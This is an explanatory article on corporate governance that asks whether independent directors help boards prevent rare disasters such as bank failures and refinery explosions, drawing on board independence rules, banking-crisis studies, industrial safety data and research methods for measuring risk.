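# Do independent directors improve oversight of catastrophic risk? Evidence from banking and industry

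## Boards, directors and rare disasters

A board of directors oversees a company's managers on behalf of the company and its shareholders. An independent director is a board member who is not an executive and has no material tie to the company or its managers. Rare disasters are harder to oversee than ordinary business. After a bank fails or a refinery explodes, reformers usually ask for more independent directors, on the theory that directors who owe the chief executive nothing will find it easier to say no. Researchers have tested this theory using data on banks in the financial crisis of 2007–2008, companies that had to change their boards when stock exchanges and the US Congress rewrote the rules, and industrial accidents.

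### What a board does

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes the board's duties in its Principles of Corporate Governance, last revised in 2023. The board chooses the chief executive, monitors their performance and replaces them when necessary. It reviews strategy, budgets, large investments and acquisitions. It also oversees risk, by deciding how much risk, and of which types, the company will accept in pursuit of its goals, and by checking that managers have a system for staying within those limits and obeying the law, including health and safety law.

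Managers, not the board, hire staff, approve loans, schedule maintenance and decide whether to shut down a unit when the pressure readings look wrong. Most non-executive directors work part-time. German law, for example, requires the supervisory board of a listed company to meet only four times a year. The country's governance code recommends that a director without an executive post at a listed company hold at most five supervisory board seats at listed companies, with a chair counting as two. Redenius-Hövermann and Strenger (2026) write in *The Governance System of Germany* that this limit protects directors' time. Directors on such a schedule know the company mainly from papers that its managers prepare. The OECD acknowledges that directors outside the management team usually see less of the company's information than its senior managers do.

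### Who sits on it

In the United States and the United Kingdom, a company has a single board, where executives and outside directors sit together. An outside director (or non-executive director) is any board member who is not an executive. The term is broader than "independent director", because a former chief executive who stays on the board after retiring is an outside director but may well fail the legal tests of independence, which vary between rulebooks.

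In Germany, a management board of full-time executives runs the company, and a separate supervisory board appoints the executives, sets their pay, advises them on strategy and has to approve major decisions. Nobody may sit on both boards. Supervisory board members can demand a report from the executives at any time and inspect the books, but the law forbids them to run the company themselves. They can dismiss executives before their term ends only for a serious reason, such as a gross breach of duty.

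German employees also have seats on the supervisory board. According to Redenius-Hövermann and Strenger, employee and union representatives fill half the seats in companies with more than 2,000 employees and a third in companies with 501 to 2,000. Shareholders elect the rest. The chair, who usually comes from the shareholders' side, can break a tie. These rules lead to large boards, averaging 15 members in Germany's biggest listed companies, compared with 10.7 in the United States and 10 in the United Kingdom. Employee representatives are outside directors in the sense above because they are not executives, but the company still pays their wages.

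The OECD (2025) compared 52 jurisdictions and found single boards in 24 of them and compulsory two-tier boards in 7. Another 18 let companies choose, and 3 offer several options, including a hybrid.

Boards hand much of their detailed work to committees. The audit committee oversees financial reporting, internal controls and the external auditor. All 52 jurisdictions provide for an audit committee, 45 through law or listing rules and 7 through a governance code. Germany made the committee compulsory only in 2021, after the fraud at the payments company Wirecard, and now requires one member with expertise in accounting and another with expertise in auditing.

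A risk committee is a board committee that oversees how the company identifies and limits its risks. Financial companies are commonly required to have one. In other companies, the audit committee often does this job, and it has some role in risk management under the law of 27 of the 52 jurisdictions and under the codes of another 15. The OECD sees a case for separating the two committees, because audit committees are short of time and many serious risks are not financial. It also suggests giving outside directors direct access to the chief risk officer (CRO), the executive who runs the company's risk-management function. The whole board normally remains responsible for the result, whatever the committees do.

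### Why catastrophic risk is hard to oversee

Catastrophic risk is a small chance of a very large loss, much of which may fall on people outside the company. In 2001 an explosion at a fertiliser factory on the outskirts of Toulouse killed 31 people, injured more than 2,500, seriously damaged around 10,000 homes and blew out windows in the city centre three kilometres away, according to the OECD's *Corporate Governance for Process Safety* (2012). When a large bank fails, losses similarly fall on creditors, deposit insurers and taxpayers, and on people who never had an account there but lose their jobs when credit dries up.

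A board can learn very little from years without a disaster. Suppose a director does not know whether a plant has a 1-in-100 or a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster each year, and thinks the two equally likely. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 90 per cent at the higher risk and about 99 per cent at the lower. After ten such years, the director should think the lower risk roughly 52 per cent likely, up from 50. It would take about 250 years without a disaster to make the odds ten to one in favour of the lower risk, assuming the plant stayed the same throughout.

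The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) warned that years without an accident can make a plant more dangerous. The panel, a group of engineers, safety specialists and former officials, examined the oil company after a fatal refinery explosion. It wrote that "people can forget to be afraid" and argued that, over time, staff understand less well what the safety systems are for, controls deteriorate, and supervisors come to accept departures from procedure.

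The OECD guide recommends following the example of organisations with a "chronic sense of unease" that stop to investigate weak signals and accept many false alarms. This is sound advice, but expensive to follow. The company pays for every needless stoppage, and nobody can tell afterwards which stoppage prevented an explosion.

Much of the loss also falls on outsiders. Directors owe their duty to the company and its shareholders. Under the OECD Principles, they have a weaker obligation to take account of workers, creditors and affected communities and to deal with them fairly. Shareholders can lose no more than they have invested. If a company worth €2 billion runs a plant that could do €10 billion of damage, a board that counts only its shareholders' losses will count a fifth of the harm. In 2005 an explosion at a petrochemical plant in Jilin, China, released over 100 tonnes of toxic chemicals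 into the Songhua river, which runs on into Russia. Four million people in a nearby city had no drinking water for four days.

Safety bodies often reply that disasters are also terrible for business. The OECD guide lists lost production, higher insurance premiums, falling share prices and, in the worst case, the end of the company, and argues that good safety management reduces downtime and makes equipment last longer. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, expects informed shareholders to act as an extra layer of safety oversight out of self-interest. This argument works well for accidents that a company can pay for, but it weakens as the possible damage grows past what the company is worth, because any further harm costs the shareholders nothing.

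### Personal safety and process safety

People who work in hazardous industries distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety means preventing frequent individual injuries such as falls and cuts, for example by fitting a handrail to a staircase. Process safety means preventing rare explosions, fires and toxic releases in plants that handle dangerous materials, for example by replacing a corroded pipe before it bursts. EHS Today's *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership* (2007) quotes the refinery panel's definition of process safety, which covers leaks, spills, over-pressures, excessive temperatures and metal fatigue. In an Associated Press (2012) story, Donald Winter, an engineering professor who chaired an inquiry into an offshore blowout, said that it is important for workers to wear the right boots, but that system safety is "fundamentally different".

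A large company has enough falls and cuts in a year to calculate an injury rate, and managers can watch the rate respond to what they do, but the company may go decades without an explosion. A board that asks for a safety figure will therefore tend to get the injury rate, and may read too much into it, as BP did according to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*. A good injury rate can still be some evidence that a company guards against explosions, because careful managers may be careful about both, but handrails that prevent falls don't stop pipes from corroding. The CSB wants boards to publish process safety figures as well, such as the number of overdue inspections and audits.

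### From warning to action

For a board to stop a disaster that is on its way, five things have to happen.

1. **The warning exists.** An inspector measures the thinning wall of a pipe, or an analyst works out what a bank's mortgages would lose if house prices fell. Sometimes nobody has looked.
2. **The warning reaches directors.** It usually has to pass through several layers of management, and anybody on the way can shorten it, soften it or leave it out.
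3. **Directors understand it.** A table of wall thicknesses or a page of loss estimates means little to somebody who does not know what a bad figure looks like.
4. **Directors want to act.** Shutting the unit or selling the mortgages costs money this year. The chief executive may object, the disaster may never come, and if it does it may mostly hurt other people.
5. **Managers comply.** Directors can give the order, but others have to carry it out. If managers drag their feet, the board can follow up, cut bonuses and in the end replace the chief executive.

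Safety bodies have drawn up similar lists. The OECD guide names four failures that recur in past accidents: leaders did not recognise that things were out of control, lacked the information for strategic decisions, misjudged the consequences of changes, or did not take the necessary action. The CSB wants directors to have timely information, at least some of them to have the training to assess it, and the board to intervene when necessary. Both treat action as a single item, but it is worth splitting because a board that does not want to act needs a different remedy from one whose orders managers ignore.

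All five steps must work for oversight to succeed. If each worked four times out of five, independently of the rest, all five would work together only about one time in three. Making one step perfect would raise that to about two in five. If any step never works, improving the others achieves nothing. A study that finds no benefit from some feature of boards is therefore hard to interpret. The feature may be useless, or it may improve one step in companies where another has failed.

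The scheme also leaves out the dangers that directors can create by approving a maintenance cut, a bonus plan that rewards output or a plan for very fast growth in lending. Under the OECD guide, leaders should check budget cuts and incentive schemes for their effect on process safety before they take effect. A board that does this well may prevent some dangers from arising.

Proposals for better boards aim at different steps. Supporters of independence mainly hope to strengthen the will to act. A director with no tie to the chief executive should be more willing to overrule that person, and to dismiss one who ignores the board, which also helps with compliance. Expertise is meant to improve understanding, whether it is financial expertise at a bank, engineering knowledge at an oil company, or risk expertise (experience in managing or supervising risk). A risk committee gives a few directors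 the time and the mandate to ask for warnings and study them. Better access to information, such as private meetings with the chief risk officer or visits to plants, should help warnings reach the board despite managers who might prefer to filter them.

Apart from their independence, directors' will to act may depend on whom they answer to. A director who is independent of the chief executive can still serve only the shareholders, who do not bear the whole loss from a disaster. Directors who answer to employees or the public might weigh that loss differently.

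Directors who keep asking for inspection results give managers a reason to collect them, although changes to the board do not themselves get a pipe inspected.

The question is whether boards with more independent directors are better at preventing rare, very costly events, and how much independence matters compared with expertise, a risk committee, good information and the interests directors serve.

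## What director independence means and why it is expected to help

In the United States, the stock exchanges decide who counts as independent. In February 2002, after a run of corporate failures, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, asked them to review their governance rules. The SEC (2003) approved new standards for the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and Nasdaq in November 2003. Most companies on either exchange must now have a majority of independent directors. A company is exempt from this rule if one person, group or other company holds more than half the votes.

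Both the NYSE and Nasdaq leave part of the decision on whether a director is independent to the company's board. The board of an NYSE company must find that the director has no material relationship with the company. The board of a Nasdaq company must find that the director has no relationship that, in its opinion, would interfere with the director's independent judgement. Directors must also meet fixed limits on pay, jobs and business dealings, which the board cannot waive.

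The UK relies on the *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024*, published by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC). Companies that depart from the Code must disclose and explain the departure. At least half the board, not counting the chair, should be independent non-executive directors. Provision 10 lists circumstances likely to impair a director's independence, but a board may still call such a director independent if it gives clear reasons. The list has changed little since 2003.

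| Tie to the company | NYSE, 2003 | Nasdaq, 2003 | UK Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Employee, or close relative of an executive officer, in the past three years | Same | Employee in the past five years; close family ties to directors, senior employees or advisers |
| Pay other than director's fees | Over $100,000 a year in the past three years | Over $60,000 a year in the current or past three years | Any amount; also share options, performance pay or a company pension |
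| Business dealings | Works for a firm whose trade with the company exceeds $1 million or 2% of the firm's revenue, whichever is more | Partner, controlling shareholder or executive officer of a firm, where trade exceeds $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is more | Material business relationship in the past three years, with no figure |
| Links between boards | The company's executives sit on the pay committee of a firm where the director is an executive | Same | Cross-directorships or other significant links with fellow directors |
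| Large shareholding | No bar | No bar | Counts against a director who represents a significant shareholder |
| Length of service | No limit | No limit | Counts against a director after nine years |

Both exchanges also disqualify people with recent ties to the company's auditor. Nasdaq raised its pay limit to $120,000 in 2008, which is also the NYSE's limit today. The SEC (2008) noted that a board must still judge whether a director who receives less than the limit is independent.

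The limits on business dealings can give odd results. Suppose a director is an executive officer of a supplier that has revenue of $500 million and sells the company $20 million of parts a year. The limit for that supplier is $10 million on the NYSE and $25 million on Nasdaq, so the director fails the NYSE test but passes the Nasdaq one. At a supplier with revenue of $50 billion, the NYSE limit is $1 billion. An executive there whose division depends on the contract could count as independent unless the board decided that the relationship was material.

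### What the tests miss

The fixed limits in these lists cover money, jobs and relatives but not friendship, so the chief executive's closest friend can pass them all. Nasdaq's general wording is broad enough to cover friendship, but the director's colleagues apply it, usually including the chief executive. In comments on the 2003 rules, the pension manager TIAA-CREF urged that boards consider a director's relationships with senior managers and other directors. The NYSE has since moved some way towards this, but only for members of the pay committee and only for relationships that arise through an affiliated company.

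The tests also ignore directors' fees. Under the American rules, a retired academic who earns $300,000 a year from a board seat, and little from anything else, is independent, while a wealthy investor who takes a $20,000 fee and does $130,000 of consulting for the company is not. The exemption is practical, since someone has to pay directors and the company is the obvious candidate. One commenter in 2003 wanted fees to be the only money an independent director could receive from the company. Even that rule would treat the academic as independent, although he or she may hesitate to object if doing so could mean losing the seat.

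Directors may also feel loyal to the chief executive who recruited them. Researchers therefore study co-opted directors, those who joined the board after the current chief executive took office. If a chief executive started in 2015 and seven of today's ten directors joined later, the board is 70% co-opted, even though all seven may pass the exchange's independence tests. The NYSE tries to limit the chief executive's influence over recruitment by requiring a nominating committee of only independent directors, but after enough years those directors may be co-opted too.

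Co-option is a rough measure of loyalty, because a nominating committee may pick somebody the chief executive did not want, and directors who were there first may have chosen the chief executive and be reluctant to admit a mistake. It can also conflict with the UK Code's nine-year criterion, which treats long service as a threat to independence. A director with twelve years on the board, under a chief executive who arrived five years ago, has served too long under that criterion but is not co-opted. If long-serving directors leave on schedule while the chief executive stays, the board becomes more co-opted as it follows the Code. The Code partly addresses this for the chair, who since 2018 should not normally remain in post more than nine years after joining the board, according to JD Supra's *New UK Corporate Governance Code published by FRC*.

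### Independent of whom?

The American tests are about independence from managers. The NYSE does not treat even a large shareholding as a bar in itself, "as the concern is independence from management". One commenter on the 2003 rules argued that owners of more than 20% of a company are the directors most independent of its managers, because they have their own stake to protect. The UK Code, by contrast, treats a director who represents a significant shareholder as possibly compromised, since that shareholder may want something the others do not.

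For example, a fund manager who holds a fifth of the shares may have no trouble firing a chief executive but still have good reason to approve a gamble whose worst losses fall on other people.

Regulators have power over directors too, especially at banks. Ferreira, Kirchmaier and colleagues (2025) note in *Boards of Banks* that regulators could remove bank directors in virtually every country they studied; Germany was the exception in their data. None of the independence tests above covers ties to a regulator. A bank director who worries about the regulator's opinion may be more careful on behalf of depositors and taxpayers, so less independence from the regulator might make a bank safer. But it could also lead every bank in a country to make the same mistake if the regulator misjudges which assets are safe.

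### An independent board with one banker

The board of Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008, was independent on paper. Richard Fuld, the chairman and chief executive, was its only executive member, and the company classed the other directors as independent. The audit committee had a designated financial expert. But Ferreira and colleagues, citing an earlier study of the board, write that only one director in 2007 had previous banking experience, while others came from fields such as broadcasting and theatrical production.

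That description is slightly unfair to the theatre producer, Roger Berlind, who had helped found a brokerage firm in 1960. But few of the directors had ever run anything like the business they were overseeing. Most of the outside directors had also joined after Fuld became chief executive in 1993, so the board was largely co-opted. Lehman shows that a company can meet the tests of independence with a board poorly placed to question its managers. The case can't show that having so few bankers on the board caused the failure, because Lehman was fairly typical in this.

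Ferreira and colleagues collected the career histories of 32,054 directors at 1,589 listed banks in 92 countries from 2000 to 2020. They counted a director as independent if BoardEx, a commercial database, listed the person as non-executive and the role's title contained the word "independent", so their measure relies on the company's own label. They counted an outside director as having banking experience if the person had previously been a manager or top executive at any bank. This leaves out people who learned about banks in other ways, for instance as supervisors.

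At the median bank, 14% of outside directors had banking experience. The share was lower at US banks than at banks elsewhere, and the gap widened over the period. In 2020 it was 17% at US banks and 24% at the others. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, several commentators blamed its directors' lack of banking expertise, as others had done with Lehman's directors.

The share of independent directors on a bank's board depended heavily on where the bank was based. In 2006, country accounted for 64% of the variation in that share, while a bank's size, profitability, leverage and market valuation together accounted for about 8%. By 2019, country's share of the variation had fallen to 48%, as boards elsewhere became more like American ones. However, country accounted for only 8 or 9% of the variation in directors' banking experience in either year. Most of that variation was specific to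 the individual bank, for reasons the researchers' data do not capture.

The most likely explanation is that governments and exchanges regulate directors' independence but mostly not their banking experience. The timing fits, because independence at US banks rose fastest between 2000 and 2005, when Congress and the exchanges were tightening their rules. But this is an inference, and countries also differ in business culture and in the supply of candidates. The researchers tested two legal features of each country, whether courts can remove bank directors and whether companies must have a single board, and neither clearly predicted independence. This test was weak, because neither feature is an independence quota.

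Directors' titles may also explain some of the differences. In 2006, the share of independent directors was 66 percentage points lower at German banks than at similar American banks, even though German supervisory boards contain no executives. A German director would not have been counted as independent unless their title included the word "independent".

Banks face several obstacles to appointing more directors with banking experience. Such directors seem to be in demand, since they hold more board seats than others, particularly at banks. Competition law may prevent a director from serving two rival banks. Independence tests also limit the choice, because some of the people who know a bank best are its former employees. In the study, boards with more independent directors tended to have less banking experience, though the relationship was weak.

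### The case for independence in four premises

The NYSE asserts that a majority of independent directors "will increase the quality of board oversight". Applied to disasters, that claim needs four premises.

1. Managers left to themselves run more risk of disaster than the owners want.
2. Independent directors can see that risk.
3. Independent directors are willing and able to make managers reduce it.
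4. The level of risk that owners want is close to what is safe for everyone else.

Managers have a motive to run too much risk if their bonuses depend on this year's profit. Putting off a pipe repair raises that profit, and the pipe may not burst until they have left. They also have reasons for caution, because their salary, reputation and often much of their wealth depend on one company, while shareholders can spread their money over hundreds. If managers are usually more cautious than shareholders, the argument that independent directors help by restraining managers' risk-taking starts from a false premise.

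Some evidence from banks points that way. Ferreira and colleagues cite work by Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz, who found that banks whose chief executives owned large stakes did no better in the crisis of 2007–2008, and if anything did worse. Owning shares should align a manager's interests more closely with those of other shareholders, so this finding doesn't fit well with the idea that banks got into trouble because managers ignored what owners wanted. An earlier study by some of the same researchers as *Boards of Banks* found that banks whose managers had more protection from shareholders in 2003 were less likely to need a bailout in 2008 and 2009. Perhaps those managers used their freedom to be careful, though protected banks may have differed in other ways.

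Independence may even make it harder to see a risk, because a director who has never worked for the company has no former colleagues there to call. The premise would be hard to defend if investigators kept finding that warnings had not reached the board, or that independent directors had received them but not understood them. The small number of bankers on bank boards is a reason to doubt the premise but does not refute it, since an intelligent outsider can learn a lot about a bank in a few years.

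Evidence that outside directors will act comes mostly from dismissals. Ferreira and colleagues note that several studies of companies other than banks have found that the make-up of the board affects whether a chief executive loses the job. This shows some willingness to confront managers. But directors who fire a chief executive after bad results can point to the share price to justify it. They have no such support when they tell a successful chief executive to pay for a precaution in a good year. The premise that independent directors will act would be weaker if they failed to pursue a clear warning, or if workers suffered more injuries at companies with more co-opted boards.

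The last premise is doubtful for any company that can do more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a bank has €100 million of assets, funded by €10 million from shareholders and €90 million from depositors and other lenders. It can make an investment with a 95% chance of gaining €2 million and a 5% chance of losing €60 million. On average the investment loses €1.1 million. But the shareholders can lose no more than their €10 million, so on average they gain €1.4 million, while lenders and whoever insures the deposits lose €2.5 million. Economists call it risk-shifting when a company takes gambles whose gains go to shareholders while the worst losses fall on creditors, insurers or the public. The example's ratio of assets to equity is realistic, since the median bank in the *Boards of Banks* data had assets of about eleven times its shareholders' equity.

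Lenders who see the danger can charge more interest or refuse to lend, which gives shareholders a reason to avoid such gambles. But depositors with government insurance have little reason to check for danger, and people who live near a refinery do not set the terms on which it borrows. Evidence that companies run for their shareholders take larger gambles with other people's money would count against the premise. Ferreira and colleagues cite one such finding, by Luc Laeven and Ross Levine, that banks with more shareholder-oriented governance took more risk.

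If shareholders want more risk than is safe for everyone else, good independent directors could make disasters more likely by pushing cautious managers to take it. David Erkens, Mingyi Hung and Pedro Matos found that financial companies with more independent boards lost more in 2007–2008, which fits this explanation. The finding also fits a simpler one, that the directors wanted less risk but failed to see how much the company was taking.

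## How researchers measure a board's effect on rare disasters

Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012), in *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, measured a financial company's losses mainly by the fall in its share price. Few people would call that a disaster in itself, but researchers use such measures because actual disasters are usually too rare for comparing different kinds of board.

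### Counting disasters

Suppose companies of some kind have a major accident once in every 1,000 company-years (one company operating for one year is a company-year), and a better board halves that rate. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, which statisticians call 80% power. The researcher also accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The number of company-years needed in each group is roughly

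n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the yearly accident rates in the two groups, and 7.84 follows from choosing 80% power and a 5% significance level. With rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, n = 7.84 × (0.001 + 0.0005) / 0.0005², or about 47,000 company-years in each group. Over those company-years, about 47 accidents would be expected under ordinary boards and 24 under better ones. With 500 companies in each group, the study would take 94 years. If better boards prevented only a fifth of accidents, each group would need about 353,000 company-years.

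No study of boards comes close. In *Endogeneity and the Dynamics of Internal Corporate Governance*, Wintoki, Linck and Netter (2012) compiled what they believed was the largest dataset to date on boards and company performance. It had just over 20,000 company-years, in which one would expect about 20 such accidents.

Bank failures are more common, at least in a crisis, so researchers can study them directly. Berger, Imbierowicz and Rauch (2012), in *The Roles of Corporate Governance in Bank Failures*, found that outside directors' shareholdings had no direct effect on defaults by US commercial banks. But failures in a crisis come in clusters. A hundred banks that fail because house prices fell provide less evidence than a hundred unrelated accidents, since the banks may share a weakness that would not matter in the next crisis.

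Most researchers therefore look for something they can measure at every company every year, hoping it correlates with the risk of disaster.

### Substitutes for a bank disaster

Tail risk is the size of a bank's losses on its worst days. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, define it as the negative of the average return on a bank's stock over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. A year has about 250 trading days, so that is about 12 days:

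tail risk = −(r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₂) / 12

where r₁ to r₁₂ are the 12 lowest daily returns. If a bank's shares fell by 9, 7, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2 per cent on those days, the falls add up to 54 and tail risk is 4.5%. The average for 72 large US banking groups from 1995 to 2010 was 4.7%.

Tail risk is easy to calculate for any listed bank, but it includes only losses that have already happened. A bank that has insured other people's mortgages against a housing crash may have a steady share price for years because it collects premiums and pays no claims. During those years its measured tail risk is low, even though a crash could ruin it. Share prices also reflect only what investors know and what they themselves stand to lose.

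Banks that fail can also drop out of the data. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, removed all banks that failed or were acquired between 2005 and 2015, leaving 94. This makes the data easier to handle but excludes the failed banks, whose boards' oversight is most in question.

Distance to default comes from a model that the economist Robert Merton published in 1974. In this model, a company is in default when its assets are worth less than its debts. The distance is the gap between the two, divided by how much the assets' value typically moves in a year. If a bank has assets of €100 million and debts of €90 million, and the assets typically move by €4 million, it is 10 / 4 = 2.5 standard deviations from default. On a bell curve, the chance of a fall that large within a year is about 0.6%. The ratings company Moody's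 uses records of actual defaults to turn a similar calculation into an expected default frequency, the estimated probability that a company will default within a year.

Unlike tail risk, expected default frequency takes account of debt. But it uses share prices to estimate how much the value of a company's assets fluctuates, so it also looks reassuring in a calm year. In December 2006, the median for the 269 financial companies that Erkens and colleagues could check works out at about 0.04%, or one default in some 2,600 company-years. Within two years, governments were rescuing banks in the United States and much of Europe.

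Crisis-period returns measure how much shareholders lost during a crisis. Beltratti and Stulz (2009), in *Why Did Some Banks Perform Better During the Credit Crisis?*, calculated share returns for 98 large banks from July 2007 to the end of 2008 and found an average of −54%. Erkens and colleagues measured returns from January 2007 to September 2008, stopping there because large government bailouts began the next month and would have affected prices.

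Crisis returns show how banks fared in a real catastrophe, but there was only one. In Beltratti and Stulz's data, the quarter of banks that did worst in the crisis lost 87% on average, after gaining 33% in 2006. The quarter that did best lost 17%, after gaining only 8%. A researcher who judged boards by 2006 returns would have favoured the boards of the banks that did worst two years later. Some of the banks that did well may have been prudent, while others may have specialised in something other than American mortgages.

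Bailouts are a measure close to what the public cares about. Ferreira, Kershaw and colleagues used them to identify banks that failed in 2008 and 2009 (*Management insulation and bank failures*, 2021). But a bailout also depends on a government's decision. De Haan and Vlahu's research survey, *Corporate governance of banks* (2013), notes that supervisors probably fear a large bank's failure more than a small one's, and that a government short of money may be unable to save a large bank. Two equally weak banks can therefore have different outcomes in the data.

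Ellul and Yerramilli define bad loans as loans at least 90 days overdue plus those on which the bank no longer books interest as income. This measure captures actual or impending losses without relying on share prices. However, loans often go bad years after the bank makes them, and the measure leaves out losses on securities, which caused several banks to fail in 2008.

Accounting figures also depend on how honestly a company reports its losses. Erkens and colleagues found larger write-downs at companies with more independent boards, and pointed out that these companies might have made worse investments, or their directors might have insisted on admitting losses sooner. Bad-loan figures have the same problem, so a good board may make either measure look worse.

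### Substitutes for an industrial disaster

In industry, researchers mostly use injury rates. The standard rate for American companies is the number of injuries that need more than first aid, or that lead to time off or a change of duties, per 200,000 hours worked. About 100 full-time employees work that many hours in a year. The rate counts a cut that needs stitches the same as a death, and it leaves out near misses, even one that could have killed twenty people.

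Even injuries can be too rare to tell one company from another. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, calculated that a company with one injury in 200,000 hours of work could have a true rate anywhere between 0.18 and 5.66 injuries per 200,000 hours. To state a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05, it would need about 300 million hours, or 150,000 people working full time for a year. They also studied records from ten companies, mostly in construction and energy, and concluded that 96–98% of the variation in injury rates was random and that injury rates had no discernible association with deaths.

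(The report gives the size of this dataset as 3.26 trillion working hours. This must be a mistake, because over the 15 years of records it would mean that ten companies employed over 100 million people full time.)

The randomness matters less for research on boards than for a manager comparing two building sites, because a study of thousands of workplaces averages much of it out. The lack of a link with deaths is a bigger problem. Deaths at ten companies may simply be too few to reveal a link, but the result is no evidence that a board which reduces cuts and falls also reduces explosions.

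Regulatory violations, such as breaches of US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) standards, can show a hazard before anyone is hurt. But inspectors have to visit a workplace to find them, so a company nobody inspects has no violations on record. A simple count also gives a missing guardrail the same weight as an untested pressure valve, unless the researcher separates them.

### When shareholders lose and the public gains

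Several of these measures rely on share prices, and shareholders' losses can rise while the public's expected losses fall, most clearly when a weak bank sells new shares.

Suppose a bank owes its lenders €100 million, and its loans are equally likely to turn out to be worth €110 million or €80 million. Shareholders get €10 million in the good case and nothing in the bad one, so their shares are worth €5 million on average. Lenders get €100 million or €80 million, an average of €90 million. Now the bank raises €4 million in cash by selling new shares. All shareholders together will get €14 million or nothing, an average of €7 million. The new investors will not pay €4 million unless their shares are worth that much, which leaves €3 million for the old shareholders. The €2 million the old shareholders lose goes to the lenders, who now get €84 million in the bad case.

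During the crisis, 57 of the 296 financial companies that Erkens and colleagues studied raised new capital. Around the announcement, their shares fell by an average of 2.29% relative to the world market, and the price of insuring their debt against default fell by about 4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) relative to an index. A share sale can be a sign of hidden losses, which should make the debt riskier, but lenders evidently thought the extra capital mattered more. Companies that raised capital were also less likely to disappear from the stock exchange during the crisis than similar companies that did not, although the statistical evidence for this is weaker.

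Researchers who judged these boards by share returns would rate them lower for a decision that made a collapse less likely. Supervisors can distort this measure in the same way. Beltratti and Stulz found that banks in countries with more powerful supervisors had worse returns, and suggested that the supervisors had made banks raise capital at shareholders' expense.

A bank's share price does not reflect the public cost of a banking crisis, which can be very large. De Haan and Vlahu cite an estimate that resolving a banking crisis has cost governments an average of about 13% of a year's national output, across 147 crises since the 1970s.

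### Why correlation misleads

Even with a perfect measure of risk, comparing companies with different boards can give the wrong answer, because companies do not get their boards at random.

Risky companies may choose different boards from safe ones. Ellul and Yerramilli describe two ways a similar problem could arise with risk controls at banks. In the hedging channel, a bank that plans to take large risks builds strong controls to manage them, so strong controls would go along with high risk even if they helped. In the business model channel, a cautious bank takes few risks and also prefers strong controls, while an aggressive bank takes more risks and prefers weak ones, so strong controls would go along with low risk even if they did nothing.

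To see which was more common, they looked at what banks did after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. A bank that adjusts its controls to its risks should strengthen them after a large loss. But banks with high tail risk in 1998 had weaker controls than others over the next decade, and did not strengthen them any faster. This fits the business model channel, so some of the apparent benefit of strong controls may come from a cautious culture.

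A company's performance also affects who sits on its board, which economists call reverse causation. A chief executive can resist new independent directors when results are good but has to accept them when results are bad. Wintoki and colleagues studied over 6,000 US companies from 1991 to 2003 and found that those with lower past profits later had a larger share of outside directors.

This can produce false results in either direction, even if outside directors have no effect on profits. If a company in long decline adds outside directors and keeps declining, comparing it with other companies makes outside directors look bad for profits. If another company adds them after one unlucky year and then returns to normal, comparing it with its own past makes it look as if the new directors rescued it.

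Wintoki and colleagues found that companies with more outside directors tended to have lower profits than other companies. In the same data, a company tended to have higher profits when it had more outside directors than its own average. When they added each company's past profits to the comparison between companies, the estimated effect of outside directors shrank by more than 90% and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

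They also used a more elaborate method, which predicts today's board from the company's older history and uses only the predicted part to estimate the board's effect. Again they found no effect. The method is valid only if the older history affects today's profits through the board alone, and their simulations showed that the usual checks often fail to detect when this assumption is wrong. The study shows that a simple correlation between boards and results is weak evidence of a board's effect, but it does not settle whether outside directors prevent disasters, because it measured ordinary profit.

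Beltratti and Stulz argue that banks were not expecting the 2007–2008 crisis when they chose their boards in 2006, and Erkens and colleagues make a similar point. This argument deals fairly well with reverse causation, but a bank's culture could still explain both its board and its losses. An aggressive bank may have chosen both its directors and its mortgages long before anybody expected a crash.

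### Natural experiments

Wintoki and colleagues call natural experiments the "gold standard" where they exist. One example is a new rule that forces some companies to change their boards, so that the change does not depend on the company's own character. Researchers commonly use such a rule in two ways.

Difference-in-differences compares changes over time. Lixiong Guo and Zhiyan Wang applied it to the 2003 stock-exchange rules, as they describe in *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024). They used injury data from 1996 to 2008 for 377 parent companies, 88 of which had to change their boards, according to Safety+Health's *Independence on corporate boards benefits worker safety, researchers say*. The steps below illustrate the method with invented numbers.

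1. Divide the companies into those that the rule forced to change (the treated group) and those that already complied (the control group).
2. Measure injuries per 100 workers before and after the rule. Say the rate falls from 8 to 6.5 in the treated group and from 7 to 6 in the control group.
3. Calculate the change in each group: −1.5 and −1.
4. Subtract the control group's change from the treated group's. The estimated effect of the rule is −0.5.

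The subtraction removes the effects of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as better equipment or a recession. It also removes fixed differences between the groups, so it does not matter that the treated companies started with more injuries. The method assumes that without the rule both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can check whether the two moved together in earlier years, but not what would have happened afterwards without the rule. When a rule makes several changes at once, it is also harder to tell which one had an effect. The 2003 rules, for example, required independent committees as well as an independent majority.

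Balasubramanyan and colleagues used the same method for the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required listed US banking groups with at least $10 billion of assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a CRO as well. The treated banks had to comply but did not yet do so in 2010, and the main control group already did. Because banks had almost five years to comply, the researchers left out the years between the law and each bank's compliance. Dodd-Frank also brought stress tests and limits on trading, so the comparison is valid only if those changes affected both groups alike.

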